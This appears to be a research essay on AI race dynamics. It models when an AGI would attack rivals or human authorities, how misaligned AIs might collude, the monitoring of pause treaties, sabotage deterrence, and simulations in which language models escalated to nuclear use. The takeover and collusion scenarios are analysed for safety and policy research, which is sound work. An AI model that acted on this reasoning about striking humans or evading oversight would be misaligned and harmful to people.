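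*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) finds the same pattern between an AGI and human authorities, with one peaceful equilibrium and one in which both sides strike. The peaceful equilibrium disappears if the AGI would do at least as well by turning on people who trust it.

A believable promise not to attack could move two AGIs from the violent equilibrium to the peaceful one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines why rivals find such promises from the United States hard to believe. A penalty that seems large today may be trivial beside what a country could gain once it has powerful AI, so an aggressive government could pretend to be restrained and wait. Even a sincere government may be replaced, or change its mind when domination becomes possible.

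But Patell and Guest point out that rivals are also unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible and whether the United States will get one. A promise then only has to reduce their fear below the level at which they would go to war. In the six-month example, lowering each AGI's estimate of the chance of an attack from 80% to 70% would be enough, although both would still think an attack likely.

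Binding agreements would change more. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's main reply is that a leader would still gain by attacking a follower that had made concessions. They make an exception for AGIs designed to tell the truth and keep their bargains, which they say would not be expected utility maximisers. That claim seems too strong, because an AGI could value keeping its word and still maximise expected utility.

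The same reader suggested that AIs might be able to make agreements that are impossible to break. Several AGIs would then act like a single one that pursues a compromise between their goals. In the AI Futures Project's account of how this might happen, the two misaligned AIs trust each other at first because neither can seize power alone. The wider deal then depends on inspections and on shutting down about 90% of the world's AI computing power, until the AIs can hand enforcement to a new system they have designed together. Even if several AGIs survived, humans might fare badly, because such an agreement would protect humans only if one of the parties cared about them.

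An agreement also needs terms that both sides recognise. Goldstein argues that wars between people and AI would be hard to limit because the two sides lack shared focal points. These are obvious limits, such as a border or a ban on attacking cities, that each side expects the other to respect. Two AGIs with similar designs might find such limits more easily.

The model also omits repeated play, which would probably encourage cooperation less here than in ordinary conflicts. Players in a repeated game often cooperate because the victim of a betrayal can punish it in the next round, but a permanently disabled AGI cannot retaliate. Repetition would mainly make failed attacks worse for the attacker. It would also let a leader postpone its decision, and the pressure to attack might grow as the follower's defence neared completion.

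There is some evidence that deadlines change how AI systems behave in conflicts. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2 lost all its games without a deadline but won 75% of those with one, and became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it was about to run out of time. Claude Sonnet 4 won every game without a deadline but only a third of those with one. The models responded to threats by escalating more often than by complying, and none chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw.

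These results fit the prediction that AGIs would fight, but the models were playing national leaders in a game, and 86% of the games ended in a knockout. Payne also found that conflict escalated faster when both sides' threats were highly credible. An AGI that makes its threat to retaliate more credible might therefore provoke the attack it wants to prevent.

### What the model's authors recommend

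Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein look for measures that would make a multipolar outcome more likely. They think influencing AGIs' beliefs and values would probably take fewer resources than changing the durations directly.

| Measure | Effect in the model | The authors' further comments |
|---|---|---|
| Find and repair flaws before takeoff | Shorter defence time | Would also help protect people |
| Limit AGIs' resources | Slower attack and defence | Would also slow AGI research |
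| Start more AGI projects | Shorter lag, more rivals to beat | Makes it harder to agree not to build AGI |
| Make AGIs more varied | Longer attack time, more gains from trade | Makes it harder to align them all by one method |
| Hide rivals' capabilities | Leader less sure of winning | Probably safe for humanity |
| Hide who is ahead | Attack less attractive, defence more so | Probably safe for humanity |
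| Make failed attacks costly | Leader needs a higher chance of winning | Probably safe for humanity |
| Limit how much an AGI values winning | Smaller gain from an attack | May also make AGIs less power-seeking |

Making an AGI care less about the future is one way to reduce the value of winning. Suppose dominance brings an extra benefit of 1 every year, forever, and a failed attack brings an immediate loss of 5. At a discount rate of r a year, the benefit is worth 1/r today. If r is 5%, the benefit is worth 20, and the leader attacks if its chance of success is above 20%. Raising r to 50% cuts the benefit to 2 and raises that threshold to about 71%.

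A developer would have to get the discount rate right in the same system that turned out to be dangerous. The reader who raised the question of equilibria also asked why a company that built an unfriendly AGI would have used such safeguards. If developers could reliably choose an AGI's discount rate, they could perhaps also give it better goals. This objection applies less to penalties for failure, since rivals and governments could impose them from outside.

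Hiding who is ahead also conflicts with other safety measures. Fudenberg and Koh want companies to reveal their internal progress so that none can secretly break an agreement to go slowly. An AGI that read these disclosures would have a good idea of its position in the race. Developers might avoid the conflict by disclosing their progress only to an outside evaluator, but a capable AGI could look for the information there.

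### Are several AGIs safer than one?

All these recommendations assume that several surviving AGIs are safer for people than one, because some of them would probably be friendly. How much this helps depends on whether people are safe as long as at least one AGI is friendly, or only if none is hostile. The table compares one AGI with ten whose values are independent.

| Chance that each AGI is friendly | One AGI is friendly | At least one of ten is friendly | All ten are friendly |
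|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | Almost 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 90% | Almost 100% | 35% |

Ten AGIs are much safer than one if a friendly AGI can protect people from the others, but much more dangerous if any hostile AGI could cause a catastrophe, for example with an engineered disease. The draft assumes a case between these two, in which friendly AGIs advocate for humanity in a world of shifting coalitions.

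The AI Futures Project is also unsure which effect would be stronger. Friendly AGIs could count on human support and would not have to keep up a false story about themselves, while hostile ones could break laws, act without permission and focus on targets that are easier to attack than to defend. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* favours having several AGIs but accepts that dangerous technology would spread, that the risk of a takeover would never fully disappear, and that competition could trap everyone in arrangements nobody wants.

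A more basic objection, raised earlier, is that AGIs trained in similar ways may all go wrong together. The reader quoted above thought a group of ten was unlikely to have exactly one friendly member, because at a given level of difficulty either nearly all the projects would tend to fail or almost none would.

If each AGI has a 10% chance of being friendly, fully shared failures lower the chance that at least one of ten is friendly from 65% to 10%, the same as for a single AGI. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the failures are fully shared and a 20% chance that they are independent. The chance of at least one friendly AGI is then

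0.8 · 10% + 0.2 · 65% ≈ 21%

That is still twice the chance with a single AGI, but the extra projects also make it harder to prevent a dangerous AGI from being built at all.

Current models do not all behave alike. In one scenario from *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a defence minister asks whether to limit autonomous weapons or accelerate their development. Claude Opus 4.5 advised a limit, while Grok 4.1 Fast advised acceleration. This difference is weak evidence against shared failures, because models that disagree here could still share a flaw in untested situations.

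People who prefer a single AGI usually want to align it themselves. According to *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), they reason that a careful project should try to finish first and compromise on safety only as much as winning requires. Shared failures weaken this plan too, because if the careful project uses the same methods as its rivals and has to hurry, its AGI may be no more likely to be friendly than theirs. Under either plan, a project that finds a better alignment method would help people more by sharing it with its rivals than by keeping it secret, unless sharing it also made the rivals' AGIs more capable.

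## Compare scenarios in months

Measuring detection, research and attack by how long they take lets us compare plans that otherwise have little in common. *Agreements Have a Clock* does this for a pause agreed by two countries. Both stop making their AI more capable but continue their safety research, and each worries that the other will secretly keep improving its AI's capabilities.

### A pause that gets harder to defend

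Suppose the follower starts to cheat. The leader needs a time D to find out and a further time ℓ to restart its own development. It is still ahead when it restarts if

D + ℓ < T

where T is the follower's catch-up time, counted from the day the cheating began. If the pause would end sooner than that anyway, the time left in the pause replaces D + ℓ.

T falls during the pause, even if the capability gap stays the same, because the follower keeps adding chips. The table applies Gan's catch-up times to a 36-month pause in which the leader needs ten months to detect cheating and can restart immediately.

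| Cheating begins in month | Catch-up time | Leader's margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 2.0 months |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.3 months |
| 12 | 8.61 months | −1.4 months |
| 18 | 7.10 months | −2.9 months |
| 24 | 5.74 months | −4.3 months |

Inspectors who are fast enough at the start would be too slow a year later. To keep a margin of two months, after one year they would have to detect cheating within 6.6 months, and after two years within 3.7 months. A treaty could instead limit new chips. If neither country's computing power grew, catch-up time would stop shrinking, though Gan assumes this growth and doesn't examine such a limit.

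The leader can be overtaken during the pause and still win the race. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months. The follower passes the leader's frozen level after a year, but then it has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's full-speed pace. By month 36 the leader has 64 times as much computing power as at the start, which gives it eight times the research capacity. It therefore completes the takeoff in 3.6 months instead of 18 and reaches TED-AI first, in month 39.6.

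So the condition above matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. It could be, since the follower is ahead for two years, which might be long enough for an attack in an LAD race. A takeoff of 3.6 months is also dangerous in itself. The AI Futures Project warns that chips left over from a pause could fuel a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed.

### When monitoring costs more than the pause is worth

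Inspectors might get lucky in the first week or find nothing for years. Gan therefore also treats detection as random, with an average of m findings a month. If w is the response window, which for the leader is the follower's catch-up time minus the time needed to restart, the chance of catching a cheat in time is

1 − e^(−mw)

Whether this deters anyone depends on what each outcome is worth. In Gan's example the values are the same for both countries.

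| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the other doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

A country that cheats gains 0.7 if it gets away with it. If the other side catches it and restarts, both race, and the cheat has lost 1.5. Cheating therefore stops paying once the chance of being caught in time reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%, which requires

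mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 0.383

Each country also has to want the agreement. Pausing is worth 1.5 more than racing, and monitoring costs each country 27m, so neither will accept more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings a month. At that rate, deterrence needs a window of at least

0.383 / 0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months

This is the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls below this window in month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would still be technically possible, but both countries would rather race than accept it.

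Deterring a country from cheating takes much less monitoring than stopping one that cheats anyway. With the minimum monitoring needed for deterrence, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Even if both countries spent as much on monitoring as they were willing to, at the start of the pause they would have slightly less than a 50% chance of catching a cheat in time. Reducing a cheat's chance of success to 10% would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what the pause is worth to it.

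Almost every number here is an assumption. The six-month lag, the 12-month catch-up time and the 18-month takeoff are judgements by the AI Futures Project. Gan chose the growth of computing power, the cost of monitoring and the values of the outcomes. The outcome values depend on the values given to survival and strategic control, which Gan says no evidence guides. Catch-up time falls because computing power grows, but month 18.9 is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last.

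### What moves the date

Gan changes the assumptions one at a time.

| Change | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries verifiably do equal safety research | 25.5 |
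| Diffusion supplies 41% of the follower's initial progress instead of 81% | 2.5 |
| The leader would gain 55% of control in an open race instead of 50% | 10.8 |
| A full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |

A two-month delay in restarting makes the agreement end eight months earlier, because the response window is shorter at every date. The safety research makes the pause more valuable, so cheating is less tempting and both countries will pay for more monitoring. With cheap monitoring, the agreement holds until too little of the 36-month pause is left for a cheat to catch up.

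A follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. This is shorter than the critical window at the original cost of monitoring, so the two couldn't make the agreement. At half that cost, the critical window is 3.45 months, so they could.

The result also depends on how dangerous the countries think a race is. In the example above, a race has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe, but Gan's takeoff simulation gives 80%. At 80%, the leader would at first rather let a cheat win than race, so its threat to restart isn't believable. After 6.1 months of safety research, the threat becomes believable and the agreement holds until month 10.4. If a full-speed takeoff is much less dangerous, with a 25% chance of catastrophe, pausing is worth so little that the agreement fails almost immediately. The AI Futures Project's own plan is for a US–Chinese pause to last five years,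 far beyond most of these dates.

### Policies that lengthen catch-up time

A leader can also try to slow the follower. The next table adds two figures to the catch-up times already given for three such policies. The first is the longest the leader could pause alone under each policy without losing its lead. The second is the chance of a catastrophe in either country if the leader pauses for that long and spends the time on safety research. Without any pause, that chance is 80%.

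| Policy | Catch-up time | Longest pause | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 12.0 months | 29% |
| Halve the growth of the follower's research capacity | 13.3 months | 13.4 months | 24% |
| Slow the follower's own research by a quarter | 13.5 months | 13.5 months | 24% |
| Halve diffusion | 14.9 months | 15.2 months | 18% |

Halving diffusion looks best in the table mostly because the follower's own research is cut by only a quarter. In the simple formula for catch-up time, with a lag of six months, halving either diffusion or the follower's research raises the catch-up time from 12 months to a little over 16. A fair comparison would use the cuts a government could achieve with the same money and political effort, but the model leaves out both the money and the effort.

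### When only the leader slows down

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed four ways for the US government to pace the country's AI companies. The government could temporarily halt improvements to frontier models. It could require companies to spend, for example, 70% of their computing power on outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish. It could forbid them to use models less than about nine months old for AI research. Or it could cap the risk each company may create, as estimated by independent assessors with access to the company's systems.

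The group thinks pacing by the United States alone could gain about a year, its estimate of how long China would need to catch up. An international agreement could gain years or even decades. But a leader that slows down without stopping can gain more than a year. A leader that puts the remaining 5% of its computing power into capability research needs about 33 months for its takeoff instead of 18, according to the takeoff formula given earlier. It stays ahead throughout Gan's simulation, although at one point its rival is only 4.5 months from catching up.

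Gan simulates a version of each proposal in which the follower races at full speed. The third and fourth columns differ only in when the danger ends.

| Rule for the leader | Shortest catch-up time reached | Catastrophe if danger ends when the first country finishes takeoff | Catastrophe if each country's danger lasts until it finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 9.9 months | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 0 months | 29% | 94% |
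| 5% for capability research, 25% for safety | 4.5 months | 41% | 86% |
| Only older models for AI research | 3.9 months | 87% | 97% |
| Cap on monthly risk | 1.5 months | 97% | 99% |

In the third column, the last two rules are worse than no rule. Both slow the leader mainly near the end of takeoff, which gives the follower time to get close while its own systems are most dangerous. Both rules would have reduced the risk if there were no follower.

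The AI Futures Project prefers the risk cap because it wants companies to go slowly late in takeoff, when the danger is greatest and AI can help most with safety research. The cap fails here for nearly the same reason, and the two views differ only on whether a rival is racing at the time. The group would also relax the cap if China sped up, whereas Gan's cap is fixed and counts only the leader's own risk, so the 97% applies to a cruder rule than the group's.

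Whether the pause or the 5% rule is safer depends on the last two columns. The pause is safer if the first country to finish can end the danger everywhere, for example by disabling the other project. If it can't, the 5% rule is slightly safer, though neither is safe. Counting the months each rule gains would not show which is safer.

### Sabotage before a project finishes

A state that fears a rival's project can also try to wreck it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend a policy called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other from building superintelligence alone by threatening to sabotage any project that endangers their survival. The threat works only if there is time to carry it out:

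time to detect the project + time to decide and prepare < time until the project gives a decisive advantage

All three times must be counted from the same day. Suppose the project takes 18 months from the start of takeoff, and a rival notices after six months and needs four more to decide and prepare. The rival strikes in month 10, with eight months to spare. If takeoff lasts nine months, the same strike comes a month too late. In an 18-month takeoff, a rival that waits until the project is halfway up Gan's capability scale, in month 15, strikes in month 19, which is also a month too late.

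A takeoff can also be too slow for sabotage to make sense. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it increased military power very quickly, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. But if early progress is visible and clearly leads to such an advantage, rivals have time to interfere. Delaney likewise expects in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a takeoff of months to years would leave enough time to notice and respond, while a sudden breakthrough might not.

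Detection may be the weakest part, as the title of AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* suggests. MIRI, a research institute that favours an international halt, points out in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that interdiction requires some level of AI progress that outsiders can monitor and stop in time. Delaney adds that there is no clear line for acting, because a country could enlarge its data centres and training runs in many small steps. Delaney also gives the counterargument that an unclear line can still deter, as it does when military aircraft approach another country's airspace, and that a state could start with small attacks to show its limits.

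Delaney treats the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, and estimates three probabilities, each conditional on the previous ones.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects a US superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70% |
| China's attacks delay US development by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |
| All three | About 25% |

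A six-month delay may be less useful than it sounds. In the earlier example, the follower was six months behind and relied on diffusion for 80% of its progress, and it needed a 12-month halt to catch up. China would therefore still be behind after a sabotage campaign that just met Delaney's standard, unless its own research was stronger than the follower's in the example.

Better security slows theft, which preserves the leader's lead, but it also makes covert sabotage harder. *Against racing to AGI* warns that deterrence would then rest on missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Delaney therefore suggests that people who favour MAIM should not want the highest level of cybersecurity. The AI Futures Project wants companies to improve security quickly while they pace, so the two plans conflict on security even though both are meant to gain time.

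### What a head start is worth

A six-month lead might decide the future, or it might no longer matter within two years. Two models from RAND, a US research organisation, examine factors that a lead measured in months does not capture.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, consider two equal countries that each choose between a careful and an accelerated programme. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both suffer an expected loss of c from accidents, misuse or war. When only one accelerates, the careful country still has a chance x of being first, where x is below 50%. A country that accelerates while the other is careful therefore gains

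(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 20%, which makes the first term 18. If c is 10, accelerating is better for each country whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, since both accelerate although both would be better off if neither did. If c is 25, a country that expects its rival to be careful prefers to be careful too. But racing is still stable, because the harm comes anyway once one country accelerates. Each country therefore needs a way to verify what the other is doing.

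In a second version, the countries invest round after round until AGI arrives. With probability p it doesn't arrive in a given round, and each country collects an interim return: C if both are careful, or F if it alone accelerates. If countries stick to one strategy throughout, both can stay careful when

C − F > ((1 − p)/p) · ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c)

In the example where c is 10 and the last bracket is 8, suppose each round lasts a year. If p is 90%, AGI is ten years away on average, and to sustain cooperation, being careful has to return only 0.9 more a year than accelerating. If p is 50%, AGI is two years away on average and the difference has to be 8. Cooperation is therefore much harder to sustain when AGI is closer, even if the two countries are exactly level.

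The model doesn't include lead time. It also lets acceleration change who gets AGI first but not when AGI arrives, so it can't represent the safety research that a faster race would leave undone. It is useful here because it separates the size of a lead from the size of the prize. If B is almost as large as A, even a long lead is hardly worth taking risks for.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) asks whether a head start in AGI would fade or grow. The model tracks the gaps between two economies in AI quality, how widely they use AI, hardware and, in some versions, other capital. Better AI leads to wider use, wider use generates experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Copying and imitation counteract this feedback by helping the follower catch up.

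When hardware is plentiful and neither gap reinforces itself, the leader pulls away if

β · ρ > λ₁ · λ₂

where β is how strongly wider use improves the leader's AI, ρ is how strongly better AI widens its use, and the two λs are the rates at which the gaps in quality and use would otherwise close. If both gaps close at a rate of 20% a year, the right side is 0.04. With β and ρ both at 0.1 the left side is 0.01, and any head start fades. With both at 0.9 it is 0.81, and the same head start keeps growing.

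Sytsma simulated thousands of combinations, with head starts of three to 24 months. The table gives the results after 20 years for economies in which investment responds quickly.

| Head start | Gap tends to close | Leader's income at least 100 times the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 46% |
| 6 months | 20% | 53% |
| 12 months | 21% | 57% |
| 24 months | 22% | 62% |

A longer head start makes extreme dominance more common but barely affects whether the gap tends to close. That depends on the feedback, which a count of months doesn't measure.

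These percentages depend on the range Sytsma chose for one crucial number, how strongly a lead in AI quality reinforces itself, so they are not probabilities for the real world. In this model, any positive value makes the gap grow. Sytsma sampled evenly from a range in which five eighths of the values are positive, so most of the simulations were bound to diverge. Divergence can also be slow. In the diverging runs that stayed below the 100-fold threshold, the leader's income after 20 years was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's.

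The type of feedback also determines how well a late response works. Sytsma tested a package of measures against the leader's chips, infrastructure and research, starting when the leader's income reached five times the follower's. At medium strength, the package prevented a 100-fold gap in 68% of the cases without self-reinforcing AI progress, but in only 6% of the cases with it. Acting earlier worked better in both groups. Sytsma's model assumes that AGI can replace human labour completely and that its owners keep it under control, so these results don't cover the takeovers that the LAD model is about.

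### The objection that there is no finish line

*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) rejects the idea of a race altogether. The space race ended when someone stood on the Moon, but in AI there is always a next model, and knowledge leaks so quickly that a leader who speeds up often speeds up its rivals too. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. The release still showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later.

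They acknowledge that some leads last. A few companies and countries have stayed ahead for decades in advanced chip-making machines and stealth aircraft, but those leads rest on factories and manufacturing experience that are hard to copy. They also accept that self-improving AI could be an exception, though they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let rivals catch up. The report that AI progress at Anthropic had reached twice its historical rate came out after they wrote. It makes the exception harder to dismiss but doesn't show how long a lead would last.

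The objection is strong against models that end at a set level of capability. Gan's takeoff ends at TED-AI, and the assumption that the first arrival ends the danger in both countries amounts to a finish line. Removing that assumption raised the chance of catastrophe after a 12-month pause from 29% to 94%.

The objection has less force against the LAD model. Arbel and Tokson themselves write that a side could win a military AI race for good only by permanently disabling its competitor, through conquest, destruction or threats. That is almost exactly what Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mean by an attack. The LAD race has a finish line because one side chooses to end the other's ability to compete, and reaching some level of AI first is not enough. Talk of winning therefore leaves out the most important step, the attack. If a government doesn't intend to attack, or couldn't do so successfully,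 a lead of a few months gives it a temporary advantage that it may have to keep paying to renew.

### A procedure for fair comparisons

Four steps prevent most of the mistakes that a common unit invites.

1. Measure every plan to the same endpoint. In the cases without self-reinforcing progress, Sytsma's medium package delayed a 100-fold income gap by 4.9 years on average when it failed to prevent one. Halving diffusion in Gan's model adds 2.9 months of catch-up time. The first number is larger, but the clocks stop at different events, so it tells us nothing about which policy is better.
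2. Start every clock on the same date. A detection time expected in the second year of a pause belongs beside the catch-up time for the second year, not the 12 months that applied at the beginning.
3. Give each duration a range, and say where it comes from.
4. Move one duration at a time to the unfavourable end of its range, and see whether the result reverses.

Suppose two countries want to know whether their pause will still be safe after a year. The best estimates are five months to detect cheating, one month to restart and 8.6 months for the follower to catch up, which leaves a margin of 2.6 months. The detection and restart times in the table are invented. The lower catch-up time is Gan's figure for a follower that gets 61% of its initial progress from diffusion instead of 81%.

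| Duration | Best estimate | Unfavourable value | Margin with the unfavourable value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 5 months | 9 months | −1.4 months |
| Restart | 1 month | 2 months | 1.6 months |
| Catch-up | 8.6 months | 5.9 months | −0.1 months |

Slow detection reverses the result, and a follower that depends less on diffusion also reverses it, by a narrow margin. A slow restart doesn't, so the countries would learn more from testing their inspectors than from refining their restart plans. They should also vary two durations together. If detection takes seven months, the pause is still safe with a one-month restart, but with a two-month restart the leader responds about 12 days too late.
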